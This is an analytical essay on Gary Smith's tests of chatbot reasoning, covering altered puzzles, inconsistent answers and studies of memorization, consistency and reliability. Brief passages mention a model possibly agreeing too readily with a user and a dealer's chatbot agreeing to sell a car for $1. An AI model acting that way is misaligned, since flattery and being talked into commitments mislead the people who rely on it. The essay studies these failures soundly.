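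Other people's results depended on the model and the wording. When one reader of Gelman's blog told ChatGPT to be concise, it answered that rotation in either direction "keeps the game identical", though it still slightly favored the right. Another reader got a correct account of the board's symmetry from OpenAI's o3-mini, but the same model told a third that there was still a "subtle difference" in perception. After the August test, a reader of *chatbot still cant handle tic tac toe* (2025) pointed out that the name GPT-5 covered several models and suspected that Smith had used a weak one. The version with longer reasoning took 27 seconds to tell this reader that an empty board "looks exactly the same", although it later gave confused answers about other details. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately identified the new game as the same as the old one.

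By January 2026, readers commenting on *Retroactively Validated Hype* reported that GPT-5.2 with extended thinking spotted the chess trick immediately. Gemini 3's fast version failed, and its thinking version recognized the mistake when a reader had it repeat the exercise. That reader warned that the puzzle and its solution were already on the web, where a chatbot could find them.

### The possum and the suspicion of patching

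Smith has long suspected that developers fix his examples one at a time. In March 2025 he predicted that ChatGPT would soon learn the two-door answer. In the Mind Matters essay *Intelligence Demands More than Pressing a Lever to Obtain Water* (2025), he wrote that training on specific loans would not carry over to subtle variations.

None of these examples demonstrates such a patch. GPT-4o mini's success with four, five and ten doors looks more like the use of a general rule than a stored answer. In October 2025, two months after Smith published GPT-5's bad advice about a car loan, the model gave the same bad advice about a refrigerator loan. Gelman expects companies to respond to such failures with broader improvements as well as patches. One of his readers added that even a narrow correction has side effects, because post-training adjusts the same model that answers every other question.

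In August 2025 Smith tested his suspicion by asking GPT-5 to draw a possum with five body parts labelled. The drawing of the animal was reasonable, but four of the five labels were wrong. The nose label pointed to a leg and the tail label to a foot.

In January 2026 Smith gave the same prompt to Google's Gemini 3 and got a primitive drawing with five correct labels. A day later it produced a more realistic drawing with six correct labels rather than five. Smith suspected that someone at Google had seen his example and trained Gemini on it. If so, small changes to the prompt should bring the errors back. When he asked for six labels, the result was badly wrong and included words such as "fileiinspie". Gemini also failed when he asked for a kangaroo with five labels and when he asked for a rabbit. When he repeated the request for six labels, he got seven, all wrong.

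The results so far fitted his suspicion. Before writing them up, he tried the original prompt twice more, and Gemini got it wrong both times. He writes in Mind Matters that he was "flabbergasted" and changed his mind. He still thought post-training was fragile, but he now accepted that random sampling could produce such a pattern without any special training.

Gemini was right in two of four attempts at the original prompt and in none of four attempts at the variations. If the wording made no difference, the chance that both correct drawings would fall among the four original attempts is 4/8 × 3/7, or about 21%. Eight drawings are therefore too few to show that the original prompt had any advantage, which supports the revision. If Smith had stopped after six, he would have published a false, or at least unsupported, conclusion about Google's training.

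The drawings are also a doubtful test of reasoning. Gemini had misspelled a word in its picture, but when Smith asked what a "sensitive vibarisaie" was, it correctly explained that he probably meant vibrissae, the scientific name for whiskers. *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics* (2025), a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, shows the same gap between text and pictures in GPT-5. A book spine in one picture reads "SMAKESPEARE", though a model that writes fluent essays on Shakespeare can obviously spell his name in text.

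In Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), the linguist Mark Liberman got equally absurd labels for a cat and a human hand. He then uploaded an existing image for GPT-5 to label and judged that it did OK, although a reader objected that the hand label sat on an empty spot. One example can't settle much, but it suggests that the trouble lies largely in generating a picture and placing text on it. Asking about a photograph would therefore be a fairer test of whether a model can tell a snout from a tail. Smith says that mistakes in images are entertaining and generally do little harm.

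### Studies that alter many puzzles

Smith used few altered puzzles and chose each one himself. Researchers have since built larger sets and compared each altered problem with its original. The early studies tested models that are now old. In 2024, Williams and Huckle published 30 easy problems that LLMs failed, 12 of them logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) credits them with showing that variations cause models to make mistakes but notes that they didn't analyse where the reasoning goes wrong. Also in 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in school mathematics problems and added irrelevant details, and common models did worse.

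In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested models including reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with small edits, calling the results "unpuzzles". One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the problem is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

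The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Adding 2 has the same effect on the remainder after division by 3 as subtracting 1, so all three remainders shift together. They start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always differ. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so their remainders would match. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so they can pair off with the 15 yellow ones, and all 47 end up maroon.

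Models that did well on the originals did poorly on the unpuzzles, often reusing steps from the harder solution. They could have been bad at the easy problems for some other reason, so Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. Every model did better when the wording no longer resembled a famous puzzle, which is strong evidence that memory of the original got in the way. It also counts against Smith's broader explanation, since changing the setting shouldn't help if the models failed simply because they don't know what words mean.

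Poor test design can exaggerate such failures. Also in 2025, Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable complexity and reported that accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain level of complexity. Critics replied that some of the problems had no solution and that the experiment may have ignored limits on how much text a model could produce. One of the rebuttals began as a joke, but Malek and colleagues consider some of its objections legitimate. When they tested models on counting words, evaluating logical formulas and planning trips, accuracy also fell as the tasks grew longer. They attribute part of the decline to small errors that add up over many steps, which is a different weakness from recalling the wrong answer.

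The most direct comparison of chatbots with people is *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), by Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, who collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 original and altered riddles ten times. A hundred adults at Princeton answered six riddles each.

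| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 would mean no connection) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). Smith has no comparable evidence that memorization caused the errors he found.

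The human results are also relevant to the complaint about leading questions. "How is that possible?" suggests a trick even when there is none, just as Smith's prompts suggest a new game. People read the same words and did much better than the models on the altered riddles. But they also missed half the genuine ones, so part of their advantage may come from a habit of taking questions literally.

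All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped the least and usually switched to a literal reading when the trick was gone. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped the most. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without its extended thinking mode and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. More time to reason might have narrowed the gap, as it apparently did for the blog readers who tried the chess and tic-tac-toe questions.

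But extra reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar puzzle. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, a pair of rabbits breeds and the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an altered version in which the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model without extended reasoning got this right. The reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci numbers.

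## Changing answers and the claim that chatbots cannot be trusted

Smith's best evidence about reliability comes from asking the same question more than once. He reported that 10 of the 20 answers in the October 2025 test of five models were right, and that every model except Copilot contradicted itself.

The statistics exercise concerned a children's baseball league with enough players for six teams in the upper division, the majors, and six in the lower division, the minors. The league instead formed seven majors teams and five minors teams, and the task was to work out how this changed the average quality of the players in each division. The average fell in both, assuming that the best minors players moved up and were weaker than the average majors player. For example, if the majors average 80 on some scale of skill, the minors average 60, and the team that moves up averages 70, the majors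 drop to (6 × 80 + 70)/7 = 78.6 and the minors to (6 × 60 − 70)/5 = 58.

GPT-5's first answer was that average quality in the minors would rise, even though the answer included the claim that their best players had left. Its answer in a new chat, that average quality would fall in both the majors and the minors, was correct. Sonnet 4.5's second answer had the right conclusion but was based on the claim that the promoted players were among the weakest in the minors. Promoting them would have raised the minors' average. Smith marked the answer correct but pointed out the bad logic, so a score of 10 out of 20 is slightly generous.

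The investment exercise came from the Motley Fool, an American investment-advice company. A "dollar machine" produces one dollar a year for ten years. The Motley Fool suggested that someone who wants an 11% return might pay $3.52 for it, because $3.52 grows to $10 in ten years at that rate. Students have to say, without calculating, whether the machine is worth more, less or exactly that. It is worth more, because $3.52 is the value of a single $10 payment after ten years, and nine of the machine's ten dollars arrive sooner. Its present value is

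1/1.11 + 1/1.11² + … + 1/1.11¹⁰ = (1 − 1.11⁻¹⁰)/0.11 = $5.89.

DeepSeek gave this figure in its first answer. In its second, it called $3.52 the fair price.

Smith's results look like this when regrouped by model and question:

| | Right twice | Changed | Wrong twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek | GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 | Copilot |
| Investment | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek | GPT-5, Copilot |

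Four of the ten pairs changed, which shows that these models could easily contradict themselves on such questions, but ten pairs are too few to estimate precisely how often they did so in general. Even if the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share that change would run from 12% to 74%, and they aren't fully independent because there were only two questions. Ten pairs of coin tosses would on average give 2.5 pairs right twice, five changed and 2.5 wrong twice, which is close to what Smith found. DeepSeek obviously wasn't answering at random when it calculated $5.89, but we can't tell from the table alone whether the models were guessing or whether some could work out the answer and others couldn't.

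Smith concluded that a model that understood a question would give essentially the same answer each time. Even if he is right, a model can be consistent without understanding the question, as Copilot was when it gave a wrong answer all four times.

### The Will Rogers joke

In *Scaling Up is Not Going to Make Large Language Models Intelligent* (October 2025), Smith describes asking GPT-5 to explain a joke by the comedian Will Rogers. Rogers said that the Okies who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. This is the baseball exercise in reverse. Both averages go up if the migrants were below Oklahoma's average but above California's, so the joke insults Californians.

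Smith asked six times, each time in a new chat, and only the fifth explanation was right. The first correctly named the statistical effect but gave Oklahoma an average IQ of 95 and California 105, then moved people with an IQ of 100, which lowers both averages. After the sixth attempt, GPT-5 produced a worked example in which Oklahomans averaged 70 and Californians 90. Moving two Oklahomans with scores of 50 and 60 raised Oklahoma's average to 80 but lowered California's to 80. The response included this drop and described the joke as an exaggeration. With three Californians scoring 30, 40 and 50, the newcomers would have raised California's average from 40 to 46.

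By the 5% standard used earlier for single failures, one right answer in six rules out a success rate above about 58% on this question. That is much firmer evidence than a single wrong answer. All five wrong answers were also based on the same assumption, that Californians were more intelligent, so they weren't just random slips.

Smith argued that a lack of data can't be the problem because the effect has its own Wikipedia page, and he concluded that larger models trained on more text won't fix it. The test shows that a model can have access to an explanation and still fail to apply it. But it involved only one model, so it can't show how a larger model, or one with more training in reasoning, would do.

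### Smith's argument

Smith doesn't set out his case in numbered steps, but in the essays from 2024 to 2026 it goes roughly like this:

1. LLMs reproduce statistical patterns in text without knowing how words relate to the real world.
2. They therefore can't tell true statements from false ones.
3. Post-training corrects the answers only to questions that the trainers anticipated.
4. People therefore shouldn't trust LLMs where mistakes are costly.

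The first step grew out of his older criticism of data mining, searching large datasets for correlations without a theory to test. In Mind Matters he cites researchers who found that Google searches for "debt" were related to movements in the Dow Jones share index. Over the seven years they studied, trading on this pattern would have earned 23.0% a year, against 2.2% for holding the shares. In the next seven years it earned 2.81%, against 8.60% for holding. Smith thinks LLMs look for correlations between words in the same way.

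In April 2024, Smith added in Mind Matters that people who know the answer to a question don't need to ask an LLM, and people who don't know it can't trust the LLM's answer. He was concerned about decisions on loans, insurance and homes, though he accepted that a bad film recommendation does little harm.

### Whether the errors show a lack of understanding

The comparison with data mining suggests that an LLM that has only picked up accidental patterns should fail on new problems, just as the debt strategy failed on new data. The studies of altered puzzles found that some do. But a chatbot also supplied the main step in the proof of a previously unsolved Erdős problem, and its trainers can't have given it that answer in advance. This counts against the third step too, at least in its strict form.

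A wrong answer also doesn't show what caused it. The model may have recalled a similar problem, agreed too readily with the user or sampled a bad word by chance. People make many of the same mistakes, and nobody concludes from this that people don't know what words mean. Andrew Gelman writes in *Retroactively Validated Hype* that he could imagine giving a reply like o1's to the relabelled chess question if he weren't paying full attention. He compares it to a student who can't answer an exam question and writes plausible filler. The student is intelligent even though the process that produced the filler isn't. Gelman suggests thinking of intelligence as something people do rather than something they are.

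A bigger weakness is how Smith treats correct answers. He attributed much of the chatbots' improvement to expert correction, and even after he withdrew his suspicion about Gemini's possum, he was still certain that no LLM really knows one body part from another. If failures show a lack of understanding and successes show only good training, no answer could count against the first step. He could avoid this by predicting which new questions a model will fail. He did so with the possum variations, which is why that test could lead him to withdraw his suspicion.

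Researchers disagree about the first step as well. In The Yale Review, Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately learns a model of the world. She also quotes Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Mitchell herself thinks that any models of the world these systems have are unlike ours. She bases this on the pattern of their errors, which includes failing questions that differ only slightly from ones they can answer.

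Reliability doesn't require understanding. One of Gelman's readers pointed out that a thermometer measures the temperature without understanding meteorology, and Smith says much the same about pocket calculators. So even if Smith is right that chatbots don't understand what they write, it doesn't follow that they can't be trusted. How well a model separates true statements from false ones has to be measured, and it varies with the model and the subject.

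### When a mistake is too costly

The fourth step depends on who would do the task otherwise. Suppose a person would get it right with probability h and a chatbot with probability p. Using the chatbot saves work worth s dollars, and a mistake costs L dollars. If nobody checks the answer, the chatbot is the better choice when

(1 − p)L < s + (1 − h)L, or p > h − s/L.

If a mistake costs $10,000, the work is worth $100 and the person is right 98% of the time, the chatbot has to be right more than 97% of the time. If the person is right only 60% of the time, the threshold is 59%. Higher stakes bring the threshold closer to the person's own accuracy but never above it. This supports Smith's warning for anyone who can consult a good adviser, but the warning is less convincing for someone who could otherwise only guess.

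Several of Gelman's readers asked for this comparison with people. One argued that lists of AI mistakes are of little use without it, because humans also give bad financial and medical advice. Smith published no human results alongside the October test, though he had used such exercises with students for decades and could presumably estimate how many students got them right.

His dilemma leaves out the many cases in which checking an answer is easier than finding it, such as the school problem about lentils and chickpeas. If 27 students like both, then 41 like only lentils, 26 like only chickpeas and 6 like neither, which adds up to 100. Gemini's answer of 34 gives a total of 93, so it must be wrong. If asking and checking take six minutes and solving the problem takes an hour, a chatbot saves time on average as long as it is right more than 10% of the time and the check catches every mistake.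 Programmers can run tests on code. Gelman's readers mentioned Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and one wrote that with Lean "you don't need to trust it at all".

The dilemma is much stronger for advice. A borrower can check GPT-5's arithmetic on a car loan, but only one who understands the time value of money can see that total interest is the wrong thing to compare, and that borrower probably didn't need to ask.

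### How Smith answers his critics

In August 2025 Smith denied in Mind Matters that he had cherry-picked GPT-5's mistakes, since he had reported all three of his prompts. Reporting every prompt rules out choosing the worst answers from many, but not choosing questions that chatbots are likely to fail. He had already used the tic-tac-toe question on four other models, and he wrote that GPT-5's trouble didn't surprise him. The October test was fairer in this respect because he took the first exercise in each book.

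Another objection is that Smith's prompts are unclear. He had asked GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 whether to borrow $1,200 for a refrigerator at 12% for one year or at 1% for 20 years. A correspondent suggested that missing details, such as how the payments worked, might have confused them. Smith reports that when he specified equal monthly payments over 12 or 240 months, GPT-5's calculation went from badly wrong to about right, so the correspondent had a point. But both models still recommended the 12% loan, even though it saves only about $45 in interest. GPT-5 wrote that the other loan "drags on for 20 years", and Smith replied that "postponed" would be a better word.

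Smith also listed real-life examples in his January 2026 Mind Matters reply to the complaint about the pointless tic-tac-toe question. Air Canada lost a lawsuit after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A New York court punished lawyers who filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1, though the dealer refused to honour the deal.

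These cases show that the failures can matter outside a test. They don't show how often such failures happen, because nobody counts the customer questions that chatbots answer correctly. In all three, the mistake got through because no one checked the chatbot's answer first.

Gelman's view differs from those of both Smith and Smith's critics. He thinks the industry often claims that AI can do something it can't yet do, but that a year later AI can do that or something like it. He contrasts this with Theranos, the blood-testing company whose technology never worked. His readers were divided. One quoted an article in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, whose author found that coding tasks that had taken five hours with AI help now often took seven or eight.

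### Consistency in newer models

Studies from 2026 mostly find more stable answers than Smith did, though they ask different kinds of questions. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) has the broadest comparison, with 270 questions that each model answered ten times. The share answered consistently ranged from 89.6% for Qwen 3 to 97.4% for Llama 4, with GPT 5.5 at 97.0%. High-quality answers could still conflict. Claude 4.7 wrote in one reply that HTTPS, the secure web protocol, guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption.

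Two smaller studies tested GPT-5, the model that misread the Will Rogers joke. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 answered eight questions about each of two cancer research papers 30 times. It gave the same response every time on 11 of the 16 items, and overall stability was 92.3%. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that both models' answers to 15 questions about bird flu kept the same central meaning over 30 repeats and five wordings of each question.

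The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference from Smith's results. A model that is right half the time will give conflicting answers in 50% of paired attempts, the maximum, but one that is right 95% of the time will do so in only 9.5%. Smith's exercises seem to have been close to the limit of what the 2025 models could do, where answers change most.

Stable answers can also be wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on exam questions about a method for managing software projects and found that total scores differed by at most 1.6 percentage points over five runs. It warns that a model can still misread the same restrictive wording every time.

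Chatbots' consistency can be compared with people's on surveys, where there is no right answer. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models each play the same 30 survey respondents 20 times and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the repeats match perfectly. The models scored from 0.52 to 0.93, and 23 of them scored at least 0.78, a published figure for real people who retake a survey. Most of these models were at least as consistent as people, so inconsistency alone can't show that something is unintelligent.

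Rewording a question is a harder test than repeating it. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 older models, including GPT-4.1, facts and mathematics questions in several wordings with the same meaning. They turned off random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems in the original wording and 89.7% on average across all the wordings. Results on individual questions changed more than the average scores suggest. For some models, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings on up to 23% of questions. This supports Smith's worry about slight variations, but newer models may well do better.

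Published scores may also overstate the accuracy of the chatbots people use. Most testers send questions to a model through its API, the connection software developers use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface, five times each in fresh chats. The API answers were more accurate by 3.4 percentage points on average, and two API attempts at the same question agreed more often, by 2.1 points. The researchers couldn't confirm that the two routes always led to exactly the same model. Smith types his questions into the ordinary chat window, so in this respect his tests are closer to what the public gets.

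### Solving hard problems and being dependable

The best current models can solve problems far harder than any that Smith has set. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and its hardest problems, in Tier 4, are at research level. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September. Such a score makes it hard to maintain that LLMs are useless for demanding reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a question on car loans, where the difficulty is in choosing what to calculate. Mitchell calls it "jagged intelligence" when success on one kind of problem is a poor guide to success on a similar one.

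METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has a measure that comes closer to Smith's concern. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate on the curve is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May, but its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

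The gap shows how quickly the length of task a model can manage shrinks as the required success rate rises. It doesn't measure changing answers, since a model that always solves four tasks and always fails a fifth also has an 80% success rate. If METR's curve kept the same shape up to 99%, and the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes. This extrapolation is rough because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and the curve may not hold so far from the data. Even so, an 80% success rate is far too low for an unchecked task that a competent person gets right 98% of the time and where the harm from a mistake is a hundred times the value of the work saved.

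*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates several things that a single success rate combines, including how consistent a system is, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. It concludes that improving capability doesn't automatically improve reliability. For Smith's loan question, recognizing a likely failure may matter most, because a borrower who gets a warning can ask someone else.
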